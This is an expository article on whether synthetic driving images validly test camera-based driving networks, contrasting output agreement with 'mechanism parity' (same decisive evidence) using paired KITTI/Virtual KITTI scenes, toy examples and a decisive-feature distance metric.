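# Synthetic test data that match a system's outputs but not its internal mechanism, and the validity of simulation-based testing

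## What a simulated test is meant to show

Simulation-based testing means running a machine on computer-generated inputs to learn how it would behave on real ones. For a self-driving car that relies on a camera, a renderer or an image model generates pictures of roads, the car's software processes them as it would camera frames, and engineers examine the output. Cheng, Stöckel and Zhao (2024), in *Instance-Level Safety-Aware Fidelity of Synthetic Data and Its Calibration*, describe this kind of testing as the norm in the car industry.

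Researchers test in simulation for practical reasons. In *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) point to traffic situations that are rare, risky or hard to reproduce. A test driver may wait years to meet a rare one, and it would be irresponsible to stage a dangerous one with real pedestrians. Roboticists have similar reasons. In *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2026), Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues add that simulated robots can run in parallel and faster than real time, at a fraction of the cost, and that an experimenter can repeat a simulated run exactly.

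A simulator also lets the tester change one thing and keep everything else the same. In *Virtual Worlds as Proxy for Multi-Object Tracking Analysis*, Gaidon, Wang and colleagues (2016) added fog to rendered driving videos without changing the cars or the camera path. The fog lowered one car-tracking program's accuracy score by 45 percentage points and another's by 57. Making the same comparison with real video would require filming the same traffic on the same street twice, once in fog and once without it.

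### From a simulated result to the road

A simulated result matters only so far as engineers can learn from it how the real car will behave on the road. Cheng and colleagues describe the hope that a failure on synthetic images will indicate a safety problem in the real car, and that an absence of failures will give strong grounds for expecting it to behave safely.

Sometimes a car fails a simulated test because of something in the image itself, such as a shadow that no real camera would record. Engineers then waste time looking for a fault the car does not have, but the search tends to expose the mistake. A pass caused by the image is harder to catch, because there are thousands of passes and nobody has a reason to investigate any one of them.

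Every simulator relies on approximations, so none avoids this problem. Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish the *reality gap* from the *performance gap*. The reality gap is the difference between the simulated and real environments, in features such as friction, lighting and sensor noise. The performance gap is the absolute difference between a fixed control policy's scores in the simulator and in reality. A policy that tolerates the differences between environments can have a small performance gap despite a large reality gap, so a tester need not reproduce the world perfectly. However, a policy trained in simulation may score highly there by exploiting the simulator's errors, in which case the score is a poor predictor of the robot's performance.

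### Paired scenes

To check whether results carry over, a tester needs a real input to compare with the synthetic one. The main experiments on this subject use *paired scenes*, each consisting of a real image and a synthetic image meant to show the same situation from the same viewpoint. The *system under test*, the trained model whose behaviour is in question, processes both. Its weights and input preprocessing stay fixed, so any difference in its behaviour has to come from the images. The *generator* produces the synthetic image, and may be, for instance, a game engine with a hand-built 3D street or a neural image model. To make the two images agree better, engineers adjust the generator and leave the system under test unchanged.

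The real halves come from KITTI, a public collection of driving recordings. In *Vision meets Robotics*, Geiger, Lenz and colleagues describe recording six hours of traffic in and around Karlsruhe, Germany, from a VW station wagon fitted with cameras, a laser scanner and a satellite-positioning unit. The drives they released all took place in daytime, on five days in September and October 2011. They planned to add recordings of night, tunnels, fog and rain later.

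The synthetic halves go back to Virtual KITTI, which Gaidon and colleagues made by rebuilding five KITTI videos in the Unity game engine. The videos show a crowded urban area, an urban road that ends in a busy intersection, another busy intersection filmed by a stationary camera, a long forest road with difficult shadows, and a highway. In each clone, the virtual camera follows the path of the real one. The team placed the cars using KITTI's measurements and the main road using the camera's position. They had no position data for trees, buildings and side roads, so they placed these by hand. They also set the sun by hand, comparing shadows and brightness with the real video. Each world took about a person-day to build. They left out pedestrians, who are harder to animate.

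*Virtual KITTI 2* (Cabon, Murray and Humenberger, 2020) rendered the same five clones again with better lighting and materials and added a second camera, but kept the geometry and trajectories unchanged. A pair from this dataset therefore agrees closely on the viewpoint and the cars, but only roughly on the rest of the scene. This makes the pairs awkward to use in a study of what a system's output depends on. *C-DFF* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026) calls pairing quality a first-order requirement, because any misalignment between the halves inflates the measured difference in evidence.

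Gaidon and colleagues ran two car trackers on real videos and on synthetic clones of them. The first tracker averaged 81.7% accuracy on the real videos and 82.2% on the clones; the second averaged 85.9% and 86.0%. They concluded that similar causes in the two worlds probably have similar effects on the trackers. This conclusion goes well beyond the scores. For each pair of videos, they had searched for tracker settings that gave high scores on both and a small difference between them, so the search favoured a small gap. The scores also measure only the trackers' output, so they don't show what caused it.

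A second result, from Cabon and colleagues, is less favorable. They trained a car detector on the five real videos and tested the resulting tracker on seven other real ones, where it reached 83.9%. When they trained the detector on the Virtual KITTI 2 clones instead, the tracker reached 71.5% on the same seven. The clones were clearly not interchangeable with the real videos for training, although they look nearly interchangeable for testing.

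Matching KITTI and Virtual KITTI 2 frames by scene, camera and frame number gives 2,126 pairs. *Quantifying Fidelity* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026) and *C-DFF* both use the full set. *Mechanism Parity* uses 96 pairs for its main benchmark and a different kind of synthetic image, generated by ControlNet, an image model that fills in a picture from a supplied layout. Safaei and colleagues trained ten versions of ControlNet to produce Virtual KITTI 2 frames from their colour-coded object maps. The synthetic images in those 96 pairs are therefore a neural network's imitations of game-engine recreations of streets in Karlsruhe.

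A simulated scene can be paired with a real one only if somebody has recorded the real one. Most of the rare and dangerous situations that justify simulation have no such recording, so a tester who validates a generator on ordinary pairs and then uses it for those situations is extrapolating. Safaei and colleagues accept this limit in *Quantifying Fidelity*. They say their comparison suits simulations that reproduce a real scene, whereas a stress test that moves the actors or injects a hazard departs from the real frame on purpose. For stress tests they suggest looser checks, such as whether the system's evidence stays stable as the tester varies the scene.

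### The three driving systems

All of this work tests the same three systems. The first predicts a steering angle, and its design follows an NVIDIA network that Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues presented in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (2016). They trained it to map raw pixels from one front-facing camera directly to a steering command. The human driver's steering was the only training signal, so the network was never explicitly trained to detect lanes. *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning* (2017) describes five convolutional layers that pick out visual features and three fully connected layers that act as a controller, but notes that training leaves no hard boundary between the two jobs.

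Safaei and colleagues' *C-DFF* describes a smaller copy, with three convolutional and two fully connected layers. It takes an image of 200 by 66 pixels and outputs a single number. It was trained on a public steering dataset from the online school Udacity.

The other two systems are parts of one network, YOLOP, built by Wu, Liao and colleagues (2021). A shared encoder turns the image into internal features, and three "heads" each turn those features into one kind of output. The drivable-area head estimates how likely each pixel is to belong to road the car may use, and the lane-line head does the same for lane markings. The studies of paired scenes leave out the third head, which detects traffic objects. Wu and colleagues trained the network on BDD100K, a large and varied collection of driving video.

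The three systems amount to only two networks, because the YOLOP heads share an encoder. Both networks learned from data other than KITTI, so the real images in each pair are also unfamiliar to them. Comparing the two halves of a pair can show whether a system behaves the same on both, but not whether it steers or marks the road well on either. All three systems also process single frames here, with no moving car, so the output on one frame doesn't affect the next.

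### The ladder of likeness

"Realistic" can mean several things, and Cheng and colleagues distinguished four levels at which a synthetic image may resemble a real one. Safaei and colleagues added evidence in *Quantifying Fidelity*.

| Level | What it compares | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Input pixels | The two images themselves | Small differences that a person overlooks but that change the output |
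| Internal features | Activity in chosen layers of the system under test | Whether those features had any effect on the output |
| Outputs | The steering angle, or the pixels marked as road or lane | Equal outputs that depend on different parts of the scene |
| Safety-relevant outputs | Whether both images lead to the same safety-critical errors | Equal errors, or equal successes, with different causes |
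| Decisive evidence | The parts of each image whose alteration would change the output | Mistakes made by the method that estimates those parts |

Only the comparison of pixels ignores the system under test. It is also the comparison most people have in mind when they praise a simulator's graphics. Cheng and colleagues use a short lemma to show how little it guarantees, which is how they interpret the engineers' saying "photo-realistic is not real". If the system's output barely changes for any image within some distance of the synthetic one, a real image within that distance must give nearly the same output. The lemma doesn't cover real images farther away, and neural networks are known to change their output after alterations too small for a person to see.

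Comparing internal features may not show how a network reached its output, because most comparisons count all of its many features. Two images may produce similar overall activation in a layer but differ in the few features that determined the steering angle. Cheng and colleagues point out that similar features do not even guarantee similar outputs.

At the safety-relevant level, the system's outputs on real and synthetic images may differ as long as the difference does not affect safety. For example, the generator may draw a pedestrian 200 metres ahead of a slow car so badly that the system detects the person in the real image but misses them in the synthetic one. Cheng and colleagues still accept the synthetic image, because a detection at that distance makes no difference to safety. But if the system misses a nearby car in the real image and detects it in the synthetic one, the simulated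 test has hidden a hazard.

So a pair can do well on one rung and badly on the next. Most testers currently settle for *output agreement*, which is how close the system's outputs are on the two halves of a pair. This is a sensible place to start, because outputs move the car and are easy to compare.

### One angle, two kinds of evidence

In *Mechanism Parity*, Safaei and colleagues describe a case that comparing outputs cannot detect. Suppose the steering network returns the same slight left turn for a real image and its synthetic counterpart. In the real image, the angle depends on the lane edges, so blurring them changes it. In the synthetic image, the angle depends on an artefact in the sky, perhaps a bright band that the generator tends to draw above left-hand bends. Blurring the band changes the angle, but blurring the lane edges does not.

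The outputs for this pair match perfectly. An engineer might then use the same generator to test how the car copes with worn lane markings. When she fades the markings in the synthetic images, the steering angle holds steady because of the band in the sky, and the system passes. A real road with worn markings has no such band, so the pass doesn't show that the car would steer correctly there.

A system has *mechanism parity* when it relies on sufficiently similar decisive evidence in both halves of a paired scene, which it does not do for this pair. Developers often tune a generator until the system's outputs on synthetic images match its outputs on real ones, but whether this also produces mechanism parity is an empirical question.

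Direct evidence on it comes from one research group and one family of paired scenes. The group's three papers are *Quantifying Fidelity*, which first appeared in December 2025, *C-DFF*, from October 2026, and *Mechanism Parity*, an extended version of the other two. Danial Safaei of the University of Warwick is the lead author of all three, and each has co-authors from the industrial software maker Siemens. A Siemens company also helped fund the work, though Safaei and colleagues state that the sponsor had no influence on the design or analysis. The ladder is not independent of the group either, since Cheng and Zhao co-authored *Quantifying Fidelity*. All three papers use the same five KITTI drives. The main benchmark in *Mechanism Parity* has 96 pairs from three of these drives, and 60 more pairs from the other two serve as a check. *Mechanism Parity* limits its claims to single-camera images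 from this dataset and makes none about whether a car would drive safely.

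## Why matching outputs leaves the mechanism open, and when that matters

The steering network turns a colour image of 200 by 66 pixels, or 39,600 numbers, into a single angle, so a vast number of images produce the same angle. An engineer who tunes a generator until the synthetic image gives the same angle as the real one imposes one equation on those 39,600 numbers. Near an ordinary image, where small changes to the pixels move the angle, that equation removes one degree of freedom and leaves 39,599. In practice the engineer accepts any angle within some tolerance, so the constraint is slightly looser.

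The two YOLOP heads are harder to match because each returns a probability for every pixel. But each input pixel has three colour values, so even a perfect match at every pixel determines only about a third of the input values.

No generator can produce every possible image. Suppose the engineer can adjust only brightness, contrast and sharpness, and must use the same setting for all scenes. Several hundred pairs then give her several hundred equations in three unknowns, and there may well be a single setting that brings the outputs closest together. The calculation compares only outputs, so that setting need not be one at which the system uses the right evidence. A neural image model such as ControlNet has far more adjustable weights than anyone has paired scenes. Many settings of those weights can match the outputs about equally well, and the one the engineer ends up with depends partly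 on where the optimiser started and how large its steps were.

### A system with two cues

A toy system responds to two cues, a lane marking and a roadside artefact such as a pale strip along the verge. Each cue has a strength between 0 and 1, and the system outputs the larger strength. In the real scene, the marking has strength 0.8 and the strip 0.3. The generator draws the marking too faintly and the strip too brightly, so in the synthetic scene the marking has strength 0.3 and the strip 0.8, and the output is 0.8 in both scenes.

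A tester now wants to know how the system handles worn markings. She fades the marking by 0.4, to a minimum of zero. The table shows the results of doing this and of weakening the strip instead.

| Change | Real scene (marking, strip) | Real output | Synthetic scene (marking, strip) | Synthetic output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8, 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.3, 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Marking faded by 0.4 | 0.4, 0.3 | 0.4 | 0, 0.8 | 0.8 |
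| Strip weakened by 0.4 | 0.8, 0 | 0.8 | 0.3, 0.4 | 0.4 |

Fading the marking halves the real output but doesn't change the synthetic one, so the tester wrongly reports that worn markings have no effect. If she weakens the strip instead, she reports a sensitivity that the system doesn't have on the real road.

The active mechanism can differ between the two scenes even though the system is frozen. The toy system applies the same rule to both, but the rule has two branches, and the input determines which one is active. Mechanism parity means that both scenes activate the same branch.

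Tuning could also produce this synthetic scene. Suppose the generator starts with the marking at 0.3 and the strip at 0.5, which gives an output of 0.5 when the target is 0.8. The engineer uses gradient descent, which changes each setting in proportion to its immediate effect on the error. Strengthening the marking slightly has no effect, because the output depends only on the larger cue, which is the strip. Gradient descent therefore leaves the marking unchanged and brightens the strip until it reaches 0.8. The output gets closer to the target at every step while the wrong cue gets stronger. If the marking had started as the larger cue, the same procedure would have strengthened the marking. Real networks are much more complicated than a maximum of two numbers, so the example shows only that this can happen.

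### Why the guarantee runs one way

The lemma behind "photo-realistic is not real" guarantees similar outputs, but it assumes similar images. Cheng and colleagues assume that the system is *locally robust* around the synthetic image, meaning that its output on any image within some radius stays within a chosen tolerance of its output on the synthetic image. They also assume that at least one real image of the same scenario lies within that radius, so the system's output on that real image is within the tolerance too.

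The published lemma has a small gap because robustness covers only distances strictly below the radius, while the real image may lie exactly at the radius. Requiring the real image to be strictly closer fixes this. To use the lemma on a large network, someone must first establish the radius, which is a bigger practical difficulty.

The toy system is robust because its output, the larger of two cues, can't change by more than the cue that changes most. But this robustness doesn't let us infer from equal outputs that the cues are similar. The real and synthetic scenes have equal outputs, although each cue differs by 0.5 between them.

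A corresponding lemma for the mechanism would be that if outputs are similar, the system depends on similar evidence. The two toy scenes refute this, because their outputs are identical but the system depends on different evidence in each. Safaei and colleagues provide another counterexample with a trained network. They built a copy of the steering network that follows a planted patch, yet agrees with the original's outputs as closely as a copy that follows the road. The lemma might hold if only one kind of evidence could ever produce a given output, but this is hard to believe on roads, where markings, kerbs, verges and the car in front all tend to indicate the same direction.

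Similar evidence doesn't guarantee similar outputs either. The output for a scene with a marking of 0.6 and a strip of 0.3 depends on the marking, as it does for the real scene, but is 0.6 instead of 0.8. In *Quantifying Fidelity*, Safaei and colleagues leave for future work the question of when matching decisive evidence would imply matching outputs. They accept a synthetic image for testing only if its pixels, output and decisive evidence are all close enough to those of some real image.

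A mismatch in the decisive cue can also be harmless. Suppose the real scene has a marking of 0.51 and a strip of 0.49, and the synthetic scene has a marking of 0.49 and a strip of 0.51. The decisive cue differs, although the scenes are almost identical. When the tester fades the marking by 0.4, the real output falls to 0.49 and the synthetic output stays at 0.51. The difference is only 0.02 because the two cues were almost equally strong in each scene. A difference in the decisive cue is therefore a reason to examine a pair more closely, but the tester still has to find out whether it would change the result of her test.

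### When outputs are enough

A tester may reply that she needs only the system's outputs, because she wants to know how often it fails, not why.

She is right about the situations she has already paired. If the system fails on 40 of the 2,126 real KITTI frames and on the synthetic counterparts of exactly those 40, its failure rate is 1.9% on both sets, whatever evidence it used. Even if the pass-or-fail verdict differs on 1% of the pairs, the two failure rates can differ by at most one percentage point, and they will usually be closer because disagreements in opposite directions cancel.

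Her argument also extends to some scenes that nobody has paired. Suppose she draws 500 scenes at random from all the situations the car will meet, pairs them, and keeps them out of the tuning. If the verdicts agree on all 500, then by ordinary sampling theory she can be 95% confident that they disagree in fewer than about 0.6% of all such situations. She doesn't need to know the mechanism for this, just as a randomised trial can show that a drug works before anybody knows how. The KITTI pairs are not such a sample, since they come from five drives and neighbouring video frames are nearly identical, but a developer with a large fleet could collect one.

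This seems to me the best argument for relying on outputs, but it only requires the simulator to reproduce situations that have already been recorded. If a tester has the real image in every pair, she can run the system on those and do without the synthetic ones. She needs a simulator for situations that haven't been recorded, and the sampling argument doesn't cover them. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this limit when discussing their own tuning method. They call it a crucial assumption that the assessment of a generator, and its best settings, carry over from paired data to scenarios without real data. Their 2024 experiments did not test this assumption.

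In an example from *Quantifying Fidelity*, the system under test outputs the same 20-degree left turn for a real image and its synthetic counterpart, but it turns because of a pedestrian ahead in the real image and because of a road sign in the synthetic one. This difference doesn't matter as long as the tester only counts verdicts on this pair. But suppose she uses the generator to build a hundred new scenes, moving the pedestrian each time but not the sign. The system keeps turning because of the sign, and she concludes that it avoids pedestrians. Comparing only safety-relevant outputs, as safety-aware fidelity does, would not have revealed the problem, because those outputs also matched on the original pair.

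Even for unrecorded situations, the mechanism matters only for some changes. In the toy example, a change that affects neither the marking nor the strip leaves both outputs at 0.8. A system can depend on the wrong cue without harm if that cue accompanies the right one everywhere the car will drive. How much parity a tester needs therefore depends on what she plans to change. If she plans to fade lane markings, she needs to know that the system depends on them to a similar degree in both worlds. She can tolerate a mismatch in how much the system depends on the colour of parked cars, provided she doesn't change those cars.

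### What controlled changes can reveal

A tester can still study the mechanism through outputs alone. Fading the marking in both toy scenes exposed the mismatch, even though the tester looked only at outputs. Decisive evidence is by definition whatever part of the input would change the output if altered, so in principle she could find it by altering parts of the input and watching the output. She can learn a good deal about the mechanism from outputs on many altered versions of a scene, but very little from one output per scene.

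D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call tests of this type *contrastive evaluations* in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. The tester modifies a single input in a chosen way and checks whether the output changes as it should. With paired scenes, she can make the same modification to both scenes in a pair and compare the responses. If the responses agree over many modifications, fewer mechanisms remain possible, though how many depends on which modifications she chooses.

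Some modifications can't distinguish the cues. If dusk halves the strength of both the marking and the strip, the output drops to 0.4 in each toy scene, and a tester who varied only the light would still believe in the match. She may also learn little from small modifications. Fading the marking by 0.05 gives outputs of 0.75 and 0.8, which many testers would count as agreement.

Redundant cues are harder to test for. If the marking and the strip both have strength 0.8, removing either one leaves the output at 0.8, and it drops only when the tester removes both. She therefore has to try combinations of cues, and 20 candidate cues have more than a million. That is too many to run for every scene, so she has to choose the ones she considers plausible. Agreement then supports the match for the cues she varied, but she hasn't tested any she didn't think of.

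The tester also needs a modified real image to match each modified synthetic one. She can blur the markings in a real photograph, but the system may respond to traces of the edit. A photograph of a road with worn markings would show a different road with different verges. This is why most simulated stress tests modify only the synthetic scene and have nothing real to compare it with. The decisive maps of Safaei and colleagues avoid part of the problem. A program searches separately for a small alteration to each image, real and synthetic, that would change the system's output. The tester doesn't have to guess the cue beforehand, but she does have to trust the search.

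### Older forms of the argument

In a classic treatment of this problem from simulation theory, Bernard Zeigler distinguishes three grades of validity. *Introduction to Systems Modeling Concepts* (Zeigler, Praehofer and Kim, 2000) traces the framework to the 1976 book *Theory of Modeling and Simulation*. A model is *replicatively valid* if it reproduces data already collected from the real system. It is *predictively valid* if it also matches data collected only after the model was built. To be *structurally valid*, it must produce the behaviour in the way the real system does, step by step.

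Modellers assess validity within an *experimental frame*, which the National Academies describe as covering "the input stimuli, outputs of interest, and context of use". A generator that matches outputs on the pairs used to tune it has something like replicative validity. If it matches them on fresh pairs, it has something like predictive validity. Mechanism parity resembles structural validity, but structure in Zeigler's sense belongs to the model of the world, while mechanism parity concerns which parts of that world the tested system uses. A simulator could get the physics of light wrong and still lead the system to use the right evidence.

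Hydrologists developed the argument furthest. They calibrate models of a river catchment by adjusting parameters, such as those for the soil, until the predicted flow matches the measured flow. Beven (2005), in *A manifesto for the equifinality thesis*, argues that for any reasonably complex model, good fits turn up across much of the range of possible parameter values, not only near the best fit. He calls this *equifinality*, a term long used in the study of landforms. Two similar hills may result from quite different processes, so a hill's shape may not be enough to identify its cause. Beven attributes the problem in hydrology largely to models with more parameters than the data can determine. Adding more realistic processes can make it worse, because each one brings new parameters, often without new measurements to set them.

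An engineer who tunes a generator to match steering angles is in much the same position. Beven wants modellers to consider all the acceptable models when judging a prediction's uncertainty. For driving, this suggests tuning several generators that match the outputs equally well and running the worn-markings test on each. If the results differ, matching the outputs is not enough to determine the test result. If they agree, that is some reassurance, although generators of similar design may share a mistake.

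In a 2006 paper, "Getting the right answers for the right reasons", the hydrologist James Kirchner argued that a model with many adjustable parameters can fit its calibration data even when its premises are unrealistic.

### The same problem in trained networks

Machine-learning researchers have met the problem in the systems they train. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define a *shortcut* as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under harder conditions. They describe rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by subtle differences in colour, even though rats see colour poorly. The rats were smelling the paint, and their apparent ability to tell the colours apart disappeared once the experimenters controlled for smell.

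Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could therefore succeed by using shape, location, or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). Testing it on new pictures with the same arrangement can't show which rule it learned. When they moved the shapes to other places, the network did no better than guessing, because it had learned location. They add that a convolutional network's design would have prevented this shortcut. Assumptions built into a system can therefore rule out some mechanisms before any testing.

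D'Amour and colleagues call the general problem *underspecification*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on held-out data of the same kind. They illustrate it with a standard epidemic model that has two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the average number of days D a person stays infectious. Early on, almost everyone is still susceptible, and infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. Early case counts can therefore be used to estimate only this difference, not β and D separately.

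For example, a growth rate of 0.1 per day fits an illness that lasts 2 days with a transmission rate of 0.6, and also one that lasts 20 days with a rate of 0.15. Under the standard equations, about 1.5% of the population is infected at the peak of the first epidemic and about 30% at the peak of the second. D'Amour and colleagues generated their data from the model itself, so the model's form was correct. Even so, the forecast depended on the starting value the fitting procedure used for the illness duration, D, and two fits that matched the early data equally well could predict peaks that differed by orders of magnitude.

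They found the same pattern in large networks. They trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random seed, the number that sets the initial weights and other chance elements of training. On ordinary test images, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. Even on the ordinary images, where their accuracy was nearly the same, two copies disagreed on about 16% of the images on average.

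In all of this work, the data are fixed and the model can vary, whereas someone testing a driving system has a fixed network and can vary the images. The hierarchy of similarity that Cheng and colleagues began and Safaei and colleagues extended addresses this second case. In *Mechanism Parity*, Safaei and colleagues distinguish their approach from related research that tracks how a model's explanations drift when its data change, or that retrains a model to stop it from using spurious cues. They leave the model unchanged and ask whether the synthetic images are fit for testing it. They describe their decisive maps as a diagnostic approximation and don't claim to recover the network's full causal structure.

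The older arguments establish that a system can give matching outputs for different reasons, but not how often a particular system does so on a particular generator's images. To find that out, a tester has to measure both whether the outputs agree and what evidence decided them, using the same image pairs.

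## Measuring output agreement and decisive evidence

Studies that compare simulated and real driving usually measure only one kind of difference. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, reviewed 235 studies and grouped their measures into four families: sensor data and perception, the driving system's behaviour, the vehicle's motion, and safety outcomes. None of these families covers decisive evidence, and only 61 of the studies reported measures from more than one family.

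The three Warwick papers measure output agreement and decisive evidence on the same pairs, with the same frozen systems. The details differ between papers, so the formulas below are from *Mechanism Parity* (November 2026) unless another paper is named.

### Making the pairs

A program can do most of the pairing, since it only has to match scene, camera and frame number. In *Quantifying Fidelity*, Safaei and colleagues use the "clone" rendering, which imitates the original light and weather, rather than the versions with fog, rain or a turned camera.

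*Mechanism Parity* also required the images to have the same dimensions, which left 950 of the 2,126 pairs. It sampled 96 of these at random: 54 from the crowded urban scene, 22 from the road with the busy intersection, and 20 from the intersection filmed by a stationary camera. The image generator works on images slightly larger than the KITTI photographs, so the study padded each input at the right and bottom and cropped the output back to the original size, which keeps every pixel in its place.

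Each of the 96 cases involves three images: the KITTI photograph, the Virtual KITTI frame the generator learned to imitate, and the image the generator produced. Safaei and colleagues compare the generated image with the Virtual KITTI frame to judge how well the generator copies. They compare it with the photograph to judge output agreement and decisive evidence. Even a generator that copied its target perfectly would therefore reproduce every difference between Virtual KITTI and KITTI.

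Two frames with the same number can differ in content. Gaidon and colleagues placed the trees and buildings by hand, so a tree may stand slightly to the left of its real position in Karlsruhe. Such errors raise the pixel difference, can lower the output agreement, and move the decisive evidence to another part of the image. Averaging over more pairs doesn't remove the effect, because distances can't be negative, so errors in opposite directions don't cancel.

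Under Cheng and colleagues' original definitions, a synthetic image is faithful if it is close enough to *any* real image that fits the same description of the scenario. This is less strict than comparing it with one paired real image. A tester with a single recording per scene can only measure the distance to that recording, which may be greater than the distance to the nearest real image but can't be smaller. Cheng and colleagues consider this conservative.

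### Scoring the outputs

If the steering angles for the real and synthetic images are θr and θs, in radians, the agreement score is

exp(−|θr − θs| / 0.2).

Equal angles score 1. The score falls to 0.78 for a gap of 0.05 radians (about 3 degrees), 0.61 for a gap of 0.1, and 0.37 for a gap of 0.2. The score depends only on the size of the gap, so it is the same whether the synthetic image makes the car turn too sharply or not sharply enough.

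For the drivable-area head, applying a cut-off to the probabilities gives a mask of the pixels that count as road. The score for two masks is the number of pixels in both divided by the number in at least one. If each mask has 1,000 pixels and they share 620, the score is 620/1,380, or 0.45.

Lane markings are too thin for this to work well. If the system marks a line four pixels wide in both images, but four pixels further left in one, the masks don't overlap at all and the score is zero. *Quantifying Fidelity* nevertheless used mask overlap for both YOLOP heads. *C-DFF* replaced it, for lane lines, with a mixture of two scores:

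0.4 × Chamfer score + 0.6 × F1.

The Chamfer score is based on the distance from each line pixel in one mask to the nearest line pixel in the other. F1 counts a line pixel as matched if the other mask has one within three pixels, then takes the harmonic mean of the two masks' matched shares, so a low share in either mask lowers the score considerably. If half of the synthetic line pixels are matched but only a quarter of the real ones are, F1 is 0.33. With a Chamfer score of 0.4, the total is 0.36.

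Agreement was poor for all three systems on the 96 pairs. The table gives the averages from *Mechanism Parity* and, for each system, one pair that Safaei and colleagues present as having high apparent fidelity.

| System | Mean, all ten generators | Mean, baseline generator | Example of "high" agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.94 |
| Drivable area | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.83 |
| Lane lines | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.20 |

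Because the exponential is convex, a mean steering score of 0.32 implies a mean angular gap of at least 0.2 × ln(1/0.32), which is about 0.23 radians or 13 degrees. Even for the baseline generator's images, this lower bound is nearly 12 degrees. The outputs in a typical pair from this benchmark therefore do not match.

Safaei and colleagues handle this by ranking each pair against the benchmark's other cases for the same system, on output agreement and visual similarity combined. They call a pair's apparent fidelity high if it ranks high. The steering example in the table is also a good match in absolute terms, with a gap of under one degree. The lane-line example, at 0.20, is a poor match but better than most. How close a match "preserved the output" implies in this benchmark therefore depends on the system.

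### Searching for the decisive evidence

Safaei and colleagues find the decisive evidence by using a program to search for a small alteration to the image that changes the output, then recording which pixels the program altered.

The program first reduces the system's output to a single number, *s*. For the steering network, *s* is the angle. For a YOLOP head, it is the probability that a pixel is road or lane marking, averaged over all pixels. The program then sets a target 0.1 away from the value of *s* for the unaltered image, in the direction opposite to the current sign or decision. For example, if the network steers left, the target is further to the right.

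Next it searches for an altered image x′ that makes the following sum as small as possible, where x is the original:

(s(x′) − target)² + w × mean|x′ − x| + 0.001 × TV(x′).

The first term is the squared distance from the target. The second penalises the average change in pixel values, which run from 0 to 1. The third penalises *total variation* (TV), a measure of how much neighbouring pixels differ, and so favours smooth images over speckled ones. Without the last two terms, the search could scatter changes over the whole image.

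The search uses gradient descent. At each step, the program calculates how each pixel affects the sum and adjusts all the pixels slightly. The search runs for 80 steps on the steering network and 60 on each YOLOP head. The weight w is 0.1 for the first half of the steps, which lets the image move towards the target. It then rises to 0.5 for steering or 0.3 for YOLOP to shrink the change.

These weights can keep the search from reaching the target. An unaltered image misses the target by 0.1, which gives a penalty of 0.1² = 0.01. In the second half of a steering search, an average pixel change of 0.02 also gives a penalty of 0.01. A larger average change therefore has a higher penalty than no change, even if it hits the target exactly, and the search may drift back towards the original image.

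The program therefore looks through all the steps, not just the last, accepts those at which the output had moved by at least 0.08, or 80% of the intended shift, and returns the accepted image with the smallest average change. If no step qualifies, it returns the image from the step at which the output moved most. A month earlier, *C-DFF* had defined the map as the change left after the optimisation. In its check on 50 synthetic images per system, half of the steering searches ended 0.40 or more from their target, while the median distances for the YOLOP heads were below 0.01.

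The *decisive map* records the average absolute change in each pixel's red, green and blue values. A pixel that goes from (0.50, 0.50, 0.50) to (0.56, 0.53, 0.50) has changes of 0.06, 0.03 and 0, so its value in the map is 0.03.

Since the program searches each image of a pair separately, a map shows where a small change would move the output from its value for that image. The lane-line head's average probability is presumably low, because markings cover a small part of most frames. If it is 0.03, it can't fall by 0.1, so the search can only raise it. The map then shows where the system would most readily report additional markings, which may not be where it found the existing ones.

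Because the smoothness term applies to the whole altered image, not only to the alteration, the search can also lower the sum a little by smoothing leaves or rough asphalt that are irrelevant to the output. If the photograph has more fine texture than its synthetic counterpart, the maps may differ slightly for that reason alone. Experiments are needed to determine how far the maps can be trusted, and Safaei and colleagues also ran some.

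The procedure takes little computing time. *Mechanism Parity* reports that one search takes about a second on a single graphics processor. The benchmark needs one map for each of 96 photographs and 960 generated images on each of three systems, so its 3,168 searches take about 50 minutes. The program needs access to the system's internal gradients, so a tester who can only submit images and see the outputs couldn't use it in this form.

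### From two maps to one distance

Individual pixels in a map are noisy, and the systems take images of different sizes, so Safaei and colleagues divide each map into a 16 by 16 grid and average the values in each cell. For the YOLOP heads, whose input is 640 by 384 pixels, a cell covers 40 by 24 pixels. The *decisive-feature distance* (DFF) is the squared difference between the real and synthetic maps, averaged over all 256 cells. The abbreviation comes from Decisive-Feature Fidelity, but DFF measures a distance, so a lower value is better.

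To illustrate the arithmetic, suppose a 2 by 2 grid has sky in the top left cell, a pole in the top right, and road in the bottom two.

| Cell | Real map | Synthetic map | Difference | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sky | 0.00 | 0.02 | +0.02 | 0.0004 |
| Pole | 0.04 | 0.01 | −0.03 | 0.0009 |
| Road, left | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0 |
| Road, right | 0.01 | 0.02 | +0.01 | 0.0001 |

The squares add up to 0.0014, and dividing by four gives a distance of 0.00035. Most of this distance comes from the pole. Both maps sum to 0.08, so the distance is entirely due to differences in where the evidence is located.

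The distance can also be large when the evidence lies in the same places. Suppose instead that the synthetic map had twice the real value in every cell: 0, 0.08, 0.06 and 0.02. The proportions would be the same too, but the distance would be 0.00065, almost twice as large as before. Larger values mean that the program had to change the image more to move the output, so the system is less sensitive to changes in that image. This difference in sensitivity is real, but the phrase "different evidence" suggests a difference in where the evidence lies.

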